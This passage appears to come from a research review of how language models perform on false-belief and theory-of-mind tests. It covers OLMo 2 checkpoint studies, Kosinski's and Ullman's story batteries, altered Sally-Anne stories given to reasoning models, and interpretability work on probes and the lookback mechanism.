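Rivière and colleagues report that OLMo 2 13B does much worse than chance on false-belief passages that end in an action, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues put it slightly above chance:

| Character's belief | Final sentence | Average over pretraining (Rivière and colleagues) | End of pretraining (Kouwenhoven and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 29.5% | 54.2% |
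| False | "thinks" | 67.5% | 93.8% |
| True | "goes to get" | 78.1% | 89.6% |
| True | "thinks" | 50.3% | 18.8% |

The choice of checkpoints explains this disagreement. Rivière and colleagues averaged over all of pretraining, including early checkpoints that had learned little. They note in their appendix that the final checkpoint scores slightly above chance on these passages, which agrees with the 54.2% from Kouwenhoven and colleagues. The two teams also scored words differently, since only Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected for longer words such as "boxcar", but this does not explain the disagreement.

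Trott and colleagues measured a higher overall accuracy for the released base model than Kouwenhoven and colleagues did at the end of pretraining, which is harder to explain. The released model had also gone through mid-training, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change during that phase, so the scoring may matter more here.

The table roughly shows what the 13B model learned late in training. With the action sentence, it chose the Start location more often for false beliefs than for true ones, by 8 percentage points on average and 44 at the end. With "thinks", the difference was 18 points on average and 13 at the end. The model became much more responsive to what the character had seen, but only when the sentence described an action. After "thinks", it mainly became more likely to choose the Start location.

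Rivière and colleagues found that, late in pretraining, accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" dropped suddenly, just as accuracy on false-belief passages with an action rose. A general drift towards the Start location would produce both changes, so the rise alone is weak evidence of belief tracking. Accuracy on true-belief passages with an action did not also fall, which is stronger evidence.

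It is hard to say how sudden these changes were. Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, which puts few of them late in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every checkpoint of the 7B model and found considerable variation between neighbouring ones.

Late gains may also come partly from the training schedule. As training goes on, developers reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie et al., 2025) compared a model trained on a full schedule of 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at the same point in a longer run, where the learning rate was still high. After identical fine-tuning, the model that had completed its schedule solved 18% of a set of easy mathematics problems within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9%. Before fine-tuning, however, their scores on tests that use next-word probabilities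 were 49.4% and 49.1%. The false-belief test is closer to these tests, so the schedule probably accounts for little of the late improvement.

### The stages after pretraining

Post-training improved OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on false-belief passages that end in an action but hardly changed it on those with "thinks". Rivière and colleagues credit SFT and DPO with the improvement. They consider false-belief passages with an action the most informative, because a model can't answer them correctly by giving the object's real location or by relying on an association with "thinks".

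Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that SFT and DPO improved false-belief accuracy, with the smallest effect on the 32B model. Post-training mostly had little effect on true-belief passages, but OLMo 2 1B became considerably worse on them when the final sentence described an action. Any gain it made on false beliefs may therefore reflect only a growing tendency to answer with the Start location. The 13B model's gains are more convincing because its true-belief accuracy changed little.

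Post-training might only teach a model to express what it already represents. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found this pattern when they asked models where objects were. Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2's written answers by up to 52 percentage points but did not improve the probabilities it gave to correct continuations. On that measure, the 1B model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Rivière and colleagues also measured probabilities, so better formatting of answers can't explain their result.

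Even training on the false-belief task itself may not teach a general skill. Sarangi and Salam (2026) trained small models on it in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* and concluded that the models had probably overfitted to a narrow kind of problem.

### Questions about the facts of the story

To test the situation model, Rivière and colleagues added four unfinished factual sentences to each passage in turn, making 768 items. They compared the probabilities of the two locations or the two names. For the story about Sean's book, the sentences and results would look like this:

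| Unfinished sentence | Right answer | OLMo 2 13B during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| "At the start of the story, Sean put the book in the" | box | generally improved before false-belief accuracy, and reached a higher level |
| "At the end of the story, the book was in the" | basket | generally improved before false-belief accuracy, and reached a higher level |
| "The person who moved the book to the basket was" | Anna | generally improved before false-belief accuracy, and reached a higher level |
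| "The person who put the book in the box was" | Sean | favoured Anna throughout |

The location results are more reliable evidence of a situation model than the name results. The two location questions have different answers, so a model with a fixed preference for one place can't get both right. A model that always favours Anna will be right about who moved the book and wrong about who put it away, which is roughly how the 13B model performs. Its correct answers about who moved the book therefore need not mean that it tracks who did what.

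The wording does not seem to be the cause. Rivière and colleagues also tested the final checkpoint with sentences that differed only in the location, "The person who put the book in the box was" and "The person who put the book in the basket was". The model still favoured the person who had moved the object.

Drożdż and Heilbron provide further evidence that tracking locations is easier than tracking beliefs. Their stories describe someone tidying a room and moving up to four objects. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, compared with 79.3% for people choosing between two answers under time pressure. Yet Pythia 12B is at chance on the false-belief test, so tracking locations is not enough to pass it. Some of the location items may be too easy, because in the printed examples of the simplest stories, the wrong continuation mentions a container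 that is not in the story. A bias towards repeating words from the story would therefore raise accuracy.

A model that tracks beliefs would be expected to learn facts before beliefs, but so would a model that uses a shortcut, such as the simple rule about who watched the move, because that rule also requires knowing both locations. The factual questions are also easier to answer by copying, since "Sean put the book in the" closely follows the wording of the story. The opposite order would have been strong evidence against belief tracking, so the order that Rivière and colleagues found removes that objection but adds only a little support.

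### Questions about the character who moved the object

The more revealing test is the one, described earlier, that asks about Anna, who moved the book herself and so always knows where it is. The psychologist Tomer Ullman had asked a similar question about a character called Mark. OLMo 2 13B not only favoured the wrong location after "Anna thinks" but was also swayed by Sean's ignorance, which multiplied the odds of the wrong answer about Anna by about 2.5. (The published description of the regression appears to reverse the comparison groups, but the text and the graph both give the effects in this direction.)

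Among the other models, only Pythia 14M, with about a thousandth as many parameters, showed the same pattern of errors as the 13B model. A model that always favours the End location gets every question about Anna right, so the larger Pythia models have an advantage here unrelated to understanding her. The 13B model's errors therefore do not make it worse than the rest at following the story. It fails partly because it has learned to respond to ignorance and to "thinks", but applies both responses to the wrong person.

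That is still evidence against the idea that the model works out each character's belief from what that character did and saw. Sean and Anna have different beliefs because they took part in different events. A model that mixes up who first put the book away, and lets Sean's absence affect its answers about what Anna thinks, does not seem to track who took part in which events. Rivière and colleagues suggest that it may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about minds. It could then answer correctly about Sean for reasons that fail when the question is about someone else.

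A model can represent a fact about a person and still give the wrong answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia 1.4B lists that paired six names with tasks, then asked for one person's task. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, to find the right answer. The probe found it in 75 of the model's 330 errors early in training and in 225 of 272 by the end. OLMo 2 13B might likewise represent Sean's part in the story when it answers incorrectly. Rivière and colleagues measured only the model's output, so their results can't rule this out.

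## Pass-or-fail test batteries and altered stories

Researchers usually test the larger commercial models by giving them a battery of stories and counting the right answers. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. In the journal version, published the following year, GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%. Much of the later research tries to explain why changes to the stories and the scoring affect the results so much.

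### Sixteen answers for one task

Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, asked an assistant who did not know the hypothesis to write 20 unexpected-contents and 20 unexpected-transfer stories. In one unexpected-contents story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. One describes what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and it checks whether the model has followed the facts. The other describes Sam phoning a friend about the bag she has found, and the correct completion is "chocolate".

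In one of the transfer stories, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home wanting to play with the cat, and the model has to complete a sentence about where he will look.

The final version of the battery gives each story three true-belief controls:

| Popcorn story | Cat story |
|---|---|
| Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label | John is there when Mark moves the cat |
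| The label matches the contents | Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back |
| A cousin phones to tell Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | Mark phones to tell John where the cat is now, and he believes it |

The model also gets a reversed copy of each of the four versions, with the two foods or the two locations swapped. Each of the eight scenarios has two sentences to complete, and the model solves the task only if it completes all sixteen correctly.

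The phone calls prevent a model from passing by checking only whether the character watched the move, a shortcut that gives the right answer on all 192 passages by Trott and colleagues. Wherever the story allows, the questions in the final battery are also about where John will look rather than where he "thinks" the cat is, so a learned association with "thinks" cannot explain most of the results.

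### How stricter scoring changed the result

Kosinski posted seven versions of the paper between February 2023 and November 2024. The table compares the scores from March 2023 with those in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024):

| Model | March 2023 | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 90% | 20% |
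| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

The first of these is the model that Trott and colleagues had tested in their original study.

After reviewers objected to features of the stories, Kosinski revised them, and GPT-3.5's score dropped from 90% to 60%. Adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20%. One revision that may have mattered a good deal was the removal of the cat story's last sentence, which stated that John did not know what had happened while he was away. That sentence gave away most of what the reader is supposed to work out.

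The second drop is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a model completes each sentence correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

probability of solving a task = p¹⁶

This gives 19% for p = 0.90 and 72% for p = 0.98. GPT-3.5's score is therefore about what one would expect from a model that gets 90% of sentences right, and GPT-4's from one that gets 98% right. These figures are rough because errors tend to cluster in the harder stories. The stricter scoring makes it very unlikely that a model solves a task by luck, since one that guessed between two words would solve one task in 65,536. But a model that gets one of the sixteen answers wrong fails the task, just as a model that gets every true-belief control wrong does.

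Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% with how six-year-olds performed in the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. Studies of children rarely score so strictly, so the comparison probably understates how often GPT-4 would answer a single question correctly. It is also weak evidence about development, because a six-year-old who fails one of sixteen questions may have lost interest.

GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks but 60% of the transfer tasks. Across the 11 models in the study, scores on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.98, and Kosinski suggests that both depend on a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs. However, the models range from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on many pairs of unrelated language tests would probably correlate strongly too.

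### Scores at the ceiling

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with people on five kinds of test. Only about 50 of the 1,907 human participants took the false-belief test. Each model took it in 15 separate chats.

All three models answered correctly, and so did nearly all the human participants. On the newly written stories, five of 51 people made one error, typically an answer such as "He'll look in the room", which doesn't specify either of the two locations. The models did equally well on published stories and on new ones with the same logic, so they had not just memorised the published wording. But when models and people all score near 100%, the test can't show whether GPT-4 is better than Llama 2, or whether either is as reliable as an adult.

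The same study shows that a biased model can score well on a test when every item has the same right answer. In the study's faux pas stories, someone says something hurtful without knowing it, such as insulting curtains that a friend has just bought. The key question is whether the speaker knew, and the right answer is always no. Llama 2 outscored people, but follow-up stories suggested that it generally tended to attribute ignorance, which happened to fit the test. A battery made up only of false-belief stories has the same weakness.

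GPT-4 scored below people on the faux pas test because it often replied that it could not tell from the story whether the speaker knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, it answered correctly every time. Pass-or-fail scoring had made GPT-4 look unable to draw the inference, when it had only avoided committing to an answer.

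### Eight small alterations

Within weeks of Kosinski's first preprint, Tomer Ullman took the popcorn and cat stories and changed each in four ways. Each change should remove the false belief, or move the question to someone who does not have one. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, gives GPT-3.5's probabilities for two unfinished sentences after each story. One names the belief ("She believes that the bag is full of" or "John thinks that the cat is in the"). The other mentions what Sam loves eating or where John will look. The table shows the probability of the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" in the bag stories and the cat's original location in the others:

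| Alteration | Sentence naming the belief | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| Mark moves the cat from *on* the basket to *on* the box | 97% | 74% |
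| Mark phones beforehand to tell John he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The wrong answer was more probable in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the transparent bag followed by "She loves eating", where "popcorn" had a probability of 58%. Ullman at first reported a failure there too, because the prompt accidentally contained two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36% to 53%, which reversed the answer. Pass-or-fail scoring would have recorded the reversed answer as a failure to understand transparency.

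In all eight stories, the wrong answer was more probable after the sentence that named the belief. This fits what Trott and colleagues and Kouwenhoven and colleagues later found, that "thinks" pushes models towards the Start location regardless of what the character saw. This effect can't be the whole explanation, since most of the wrong answers remain without a belief verb.

Some of the altered stories are also less clear than the word "trivial" suggests. Even after Mark has phoned, the cat story still ends with the statement that John does not know what happened in the room while he was away. In the version about Mark, this becomes a statement that *neither* man knows what happened while they were away. That is compatible with Mark remembering what he did before he left, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that he has forgotten.

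Kosinski objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails. Ullman argues that failures on such simple changes should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply.

Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. They could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar plot or had overlooked physical details such as transparency. Either way, failing an altered story is not enough to show that someone lacks a theory of mind.

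### Newer models and the familiar plot

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) answered the complaint about sample size in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* by applying Ullman's alterations to the rest of Kosinski's stories. They gave the resulting 183 questions to several GPT models in multiple-choice form. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from its owner.

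GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the original transfer stories, but never on the stories with transparent containers or those where the object was on a container instead of in it. The older text-davinci-002 had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two alterations. It also scored higher than GPT-4 on questions about the other person, like Ullman's question about Mark, with 93.8% against GPT-4's 68.8%.

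The newer model may have done worse because it had a stronger preference for the answer that usually goes with a Sally-Anne plot. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar trade-off: as open models got larger, their accuracy rose on false-belief passages and fell on true-belief ones. But GPT-4 also improved to 83.3% on stories in which someone tells the character about the move. A simple preference for the original location would have lowered that score, so GPT-4 did use information about what the character had learned, at least when that information was explicit in the story.

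Shapira and colleagues also describe an error by ChatGPT on a story in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring. It answered correctly on the false-belief version, in which Natalie does leave the room. In the altered story, it apparently assumed that she had left, as a character normally does in such stories.

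The researchers suggest two reasons for errors like this. People rarely write stories in which everyone knows the obvious facts, so a model trained on their writing may be biased towards surprising outcomes. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that the story quotes twice but the person looking at it can't read.

### Memorised stories

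One concern is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. The models in the study are unlikely to have trained on the stories themselves, because Kosinski's assistant wrote them in August 2021 and the training data was collected before September of that year. However, the models had almost certainly encountered the plot. Kosinski argues that memorised answers would not be enough, because a model would still have to adapt them to the controls and the reversed versions.

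Shapira and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that models had trained on test questions. They used SocialIQa, a large set of questions about everyday social situations, whose developers have kept one set of test questions secret. A model that had trained on the public test questions should do better on those than on the secret ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no significant difference on 11 random samples of 100 questions from each set. The researchers call this result inconclusive, and SocialIQa is not a false-belief test.

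They also point out that OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks. One BIG-bench task asks what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen". GPT-4 was right on 43% of these, while always giving the most common answer would score 63%. If GPT-4 was trained on this task's questions, the training did not help much.

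Exact copies of test items are the easiest contamination to detect, but probably not the most important here. A model that has learned how Sally-Anne stories usually end can do well on a new one with different names and objects, and most "new" test stories change only those details. Searching the training data for the test items, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for OLMo, would not reveal this learned pattern. Altered stories are more informative because the usual ending is wrong for them.

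### Training on the tests deliberately

Another way to study the effect of exposure is to train a model on such tests and see what it learns. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained small models by rewarding right answers on three sets of theory-of-mind questions (HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM), then tested them on other sets, such as OpenToM. Their 2026 paper reports that improvements on the other sets appeared unpredictably during training, and that models that improved on one of these sets did not generally improve on the rest. If the models had learned to track beliefs, the gains should have been steadier and appeared across more of the sets.

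*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, offers a likely explanation. It examines the data used for this kind of training and finds tasks on which shortcuts alone can reach 99% accuracy. Shortcuts work especially well on questions about belief, which a model can often answer by tracking where things are, and less well on questions about what someone intends. In *TOM-RL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and raise the possibility that the benchmarks do not require human-like reasoning at all.

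These results apply to small models and to training on narrow sets of questions. They don't show that a large model trained on millions of ordinary stories learns the same way. But they make a high score hard to interpret if the developer trained the model on similar tests, and outsiders usually can't check whether that happened.

### From seeing to knowing

A model may fail the story about the transparent bag because it expects a false belief, or because it misses an everyday inference. To get from "the bag is transparent" to "Sam knows it contains popcorn", a reader has to infer that people can see into the bag, that Sam looks at it while reading the label, and that she recognises what is in it. Kosinski had suggested that GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency, much as a child may fail an intelligence test by not knowing what a regatta is.

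Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested these steps one at a time by spelling them out. They started with 14 transparent-container stories based on the set by Shapira and colleagues, added a phrase, and sampled 20 answers to each story. There were two options, so guessing would give 50%:

| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
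| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what the *label* says | not tested | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which is evidence against Kosinski's suggestion. The result also counts against a remark in the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that models learn only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. GPT-4 may not know what such a bag looks like, but telling it that anyone can see inside should have made up for that.

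The large improvement came only when the story stated that the character recognised the contents. GPT-4 got only 27% right with an almost identical sentence about recognising the label, so the extra length and the word "recognises" do not explain the gain. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what it holds. They also argue that the model was doing more than matching the story to a familiar pattern, because the successful version is no closer to Kosinski's originals than the others are.

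However, the successful version nearly gives the answer away. It states that the character recognises the ice cream, so the model only has to prefer this to the misleading label. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the missing inference, from seeing to knowing, is also part of theory of mind. Young children learn it too. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 failed to work out what the character knew, and suggests that it could use that knowledge once the story supplied it. GPT-3.5 mostly could not, since it remained near chance even with the strongest hint.

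### Writing out the steps

If models miss inferences, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks them to write down each step, might help. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote seven new scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each. Five of the alterations come from Ullman. The others include a known trickster who gives misleading information, an object that changes by itself, and clues about what a character's parents believe she likes. Each model answered once directly and once after recording the character's belief sentence by sentence.

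The table gives average accuracy for six open models from 2023 and 2024:

| Version | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered false-belief story | 67% | 90% |
| Irrelevant details added | 67% | 79% |
| Question about another character | 72% | 77% |
| Information from a known trickster | 36% | 61% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| "In" changed to "on" or similar | 33% | 24% |
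| Label the character can't interpret | 35% | 27% |
| Belief inferred from someone's known tastes | 38% | 26% |
| Object that changes by itself | 56% | 44% |

Step-by-step answers helped most on the unaltered stories and those about the trickster. They did not fix the failures on the spatial alterations, and they may have worsened performance on some other alterations. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a long series of steps may weaken the influence of a crucial detail that comes early in the story, such as a character's inability to read.

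The losses are less certain than the gains. Judging by the percentages, each model answered at most 14 questions of each kind, so one answer can change its score by seven points or more. An average over six models covers at most about 80 answers. The 25-point gain on the trickster stories is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 12-point loss could be.

The small number of questions also weakens the study's definition of robustness. Nickel and colleagues call a model robust if it scores above 50% on all ten alterations, and none did. The best models, Llama 3 70B and DBRX, passed about five when answering directly and seven with step-by-step reasoning. But a model that guessed between two answers would score above 50% on 14 questions about 40% of the time, so passing an alteration means little. The drop in Llama 3 70B's scores is clearer evidence. It got every unaltered story right with both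 methods, but when "in" was changed to "on", it got only 20% of the questions right answering directly and 40% with step-by-step reasoning.

Models were more likely to answer correctly when their written steps were correct, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.58. Nickel and colleagues take this as a sign that the models mostly follow their own reasoning. But an easy story would also make both the steps and the answer more likely to be correct, so the correlation does not prove that correct steps lead to correct answers. The study did not test people on the altered stories, and it left out models trained to reason because the format of those models' reasoning is hard to control.

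### What reasoning models still get wrong

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which work through a problem before answering. They also ran Claude with its reasoning turned off. Every model got full marks on the standard Sally-Anne stories. On second-order versions, which ask what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini lost points.

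For the alterations, the researchers wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case newer models had trained on the originals. The table shows the share of available points on two questions for each alteration:

| Alteration | GPT-5 | Claude | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a false label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
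| Label the character can't use | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| A friend reveals the contents | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| The character wrote the label | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Transparent containers in a transfer story | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Object *on* the containers in a transfer story | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

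Small differences in score are not meaningful because each row has only two questions, and the researchers sometimes gave half marks to a model that corrected itself. For example, Claude answered without reasoning that Jake would believe a box contained shoes, although Jake had just filled it with toys and written the false label himself. When asked why, Claude changed its answer, and the researchers gave it a point.

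Reasoning models still do badly when an object moves between transparent containers or from the top of one thing to the top of another, the same two alterations on which GPT-4 scored zero three years earlier. They now mostly solve the other five alterations that de Haan and colleagues tested. The researchers do not report results for questions about the person who moved the object, so it is unclear whether reasoning models still make the mistake that GPT-3.5 made about Mark.

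In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude calls this "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on the task with a transparent, falsely labelled container, so they can infer that a character sees what is in plain view. They fail to do so mainly when the story follows the Sally-Anne plot, and Claude's comment suggests that it recognised the plot and gave the usual answer.

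The question may also be ambiguous. Adu has no need to look for the flower if he has come into the room and seen it on the suitcase, but he will expect it to be on the chest if he is still on his way in. Claude's summary mentions only that he returns from school. An opaque container removes this ambiguity, because he has to search in either case. GPT-3.5 made the error even when John looked carefully around the room, but for the newer models, a story that states what the character sees on arrival would be a fairer test. Human answers to the same stories would also make the test fairer, but de Haan and colleagues did not collect them.

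GPT-5 also avoids an error that its predecessors made on another altered story. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test in which an object moves from a blue container to a red one and the containers also change places. GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the blue container, where the character believes the object to be, at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o sometimes chose the container that now stood where the blue one had been. A person might also go to the usual spot before noticing the colour, so this prediction is not absurd.

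The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but being brittle under simple changes. For reasoning models, the evidence from altered Sally-Anne stories supports the claim of brittleness mainly for the two spatial alterations. Broader tests reveal other weaknesses. *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, reports that models score nearly perfectly on simple tasks but often err when they have to explain why a character acted or keep a belief separate from reality. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most common mistake on a question about what a boy believed his mother knew. The error may come from having to track one person's belief about another's knowledge, which the simple Sally-Anne story does not require, so it does not necessarily mean that the model would fail that story.

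## Evidence from inside the models

Two models can give the same answers to every Sally-Anne story and reach them in different ways. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. A robot programmed to move its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view would also pass, without recognising its reflection. Anyone could discover this by reading the robot's program, but nobody writes the rules that a language model follows, so researchers have to infer them from the numbers it computes as it processes a story.

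Current models process text in a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer adds to them. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Sean thinks the book is in the", the activations at the last "the" can therefore contain information about Sean, the book and the box, and the model computes its next-word probabilities from those activations.

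A researcher can train a linear probe to read a piece of information from these activations. But the probe is a separate program, and it may find information that has no effect on the model's answer. To show that the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and check that the answer changes as expected.

### Reading beliefs with linear probes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct with stories from a collection called BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. The researchers added a statement about the milk to the end of the story and labelled it twice, once from Noor's point of view and once according to the facts:

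| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

For each attention head, they trained one probe to predict Noor's label and another to predict the factual one:

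probability that the statement is true = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the head's activations at the last token, w and b are numbers fitted during training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Probes on many heads predicted the factual label accurately. For Noor's label, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on stories they had not been trained on.

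A probe could not reach that score by detecting only the words "does not see". Noor's label matches the factual label if Noor saw the swap and is the opposite otherwise, so predicting it takes both what Noor saw and which milk the statement names. A linear probe can only add up separate pieces of evidence, so the heads must already combine these two facts. But a model following the simple rule about who watched the move would combine them too, so the probe can't show that the model represents a belief.

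Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) tested such probes on varied prompts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the facts of a story remained easy to read, but a character's belief became harder to read, even after changes that should not matter. Models' internal representations of belief are therefore brittle, as are their answers to altered stories. Larger and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs more reliably. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also find a character's belief in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video.

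### Changing the activations

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether the information affects the model's answers. They took the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations in a chosen direction while the model answered:

new activations = old activations + α × s × d

The direction d comes from a probe, s is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. The table shows accuracy on two-option questions about what the character believes. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

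| Direction of the shift | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Towards "true for the character but false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

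A random shift made little difference, so the large changes in the last row are not just the result of disturbing the model. Shifting Mistral towards "true for the character" made little difference either, although the probes could decode the character's belief from some of the same heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts overpowered it.

Mistral may not have become better at tracking beliefs, even though the last row shows the most impressive result. Without a shift, Mistral was biased towards reality and got only a third of the false-belief questions right. Pushing a model with this bias away from reality can raise its false-belief score without making it more sensitive to what the character saw. True-belief accuracy fell in both models, as expected if this explanation is right, although Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's drop to answers in an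 invalid format. DeepSeek got many more false-belief stories right, but hardly any more complete pairs.

The directions carry over only partly to other questions. Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with belief questions to questions about what the character will do. Mistral's share of complete pairs rose from 26% to 33%, and DeepSeek's from 31% to 37%. On questions that work backwards from an action to a belief, Mistral's share rose from 16% to 22%, but DeepSeek's fell from 29% to 28%. All these questions come from BigToM, whose stories follow a common template.

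### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a sequence of steps by which a model answers a belief question and then tested each step. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" The model reaches "beer" as follows:

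1. **Numbering.** The model marks Bob as the first character and Carla as the second, the bottle as the first object and the cup as the second, and beer as the first drink and coffee as the second. These marks, called ordering IDs, record only the position of each item among others of its kind.
2. **Binding.** By about layers 33 to 38, the activations at "beer" contain copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle, along with the mark "first drink". The activations at "coffee" contain the marks for Carla and the cup, along with "second drink".
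3. **Finding the right drink.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the copies at "beer" and bring back the mark "first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
4. **Retrieving the word.** Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "first drink" to find the word itself and bring back "beer". This is the answer lookback.

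In steps 3 and 4, the model uses one copy of a mark to find another copy earlier in the text. The model processes the story before it reaches the question. Storing marks beside useful information lets it find that information when the question comes, without computing every possible answer in advance.

The main evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the run on the coffee story.

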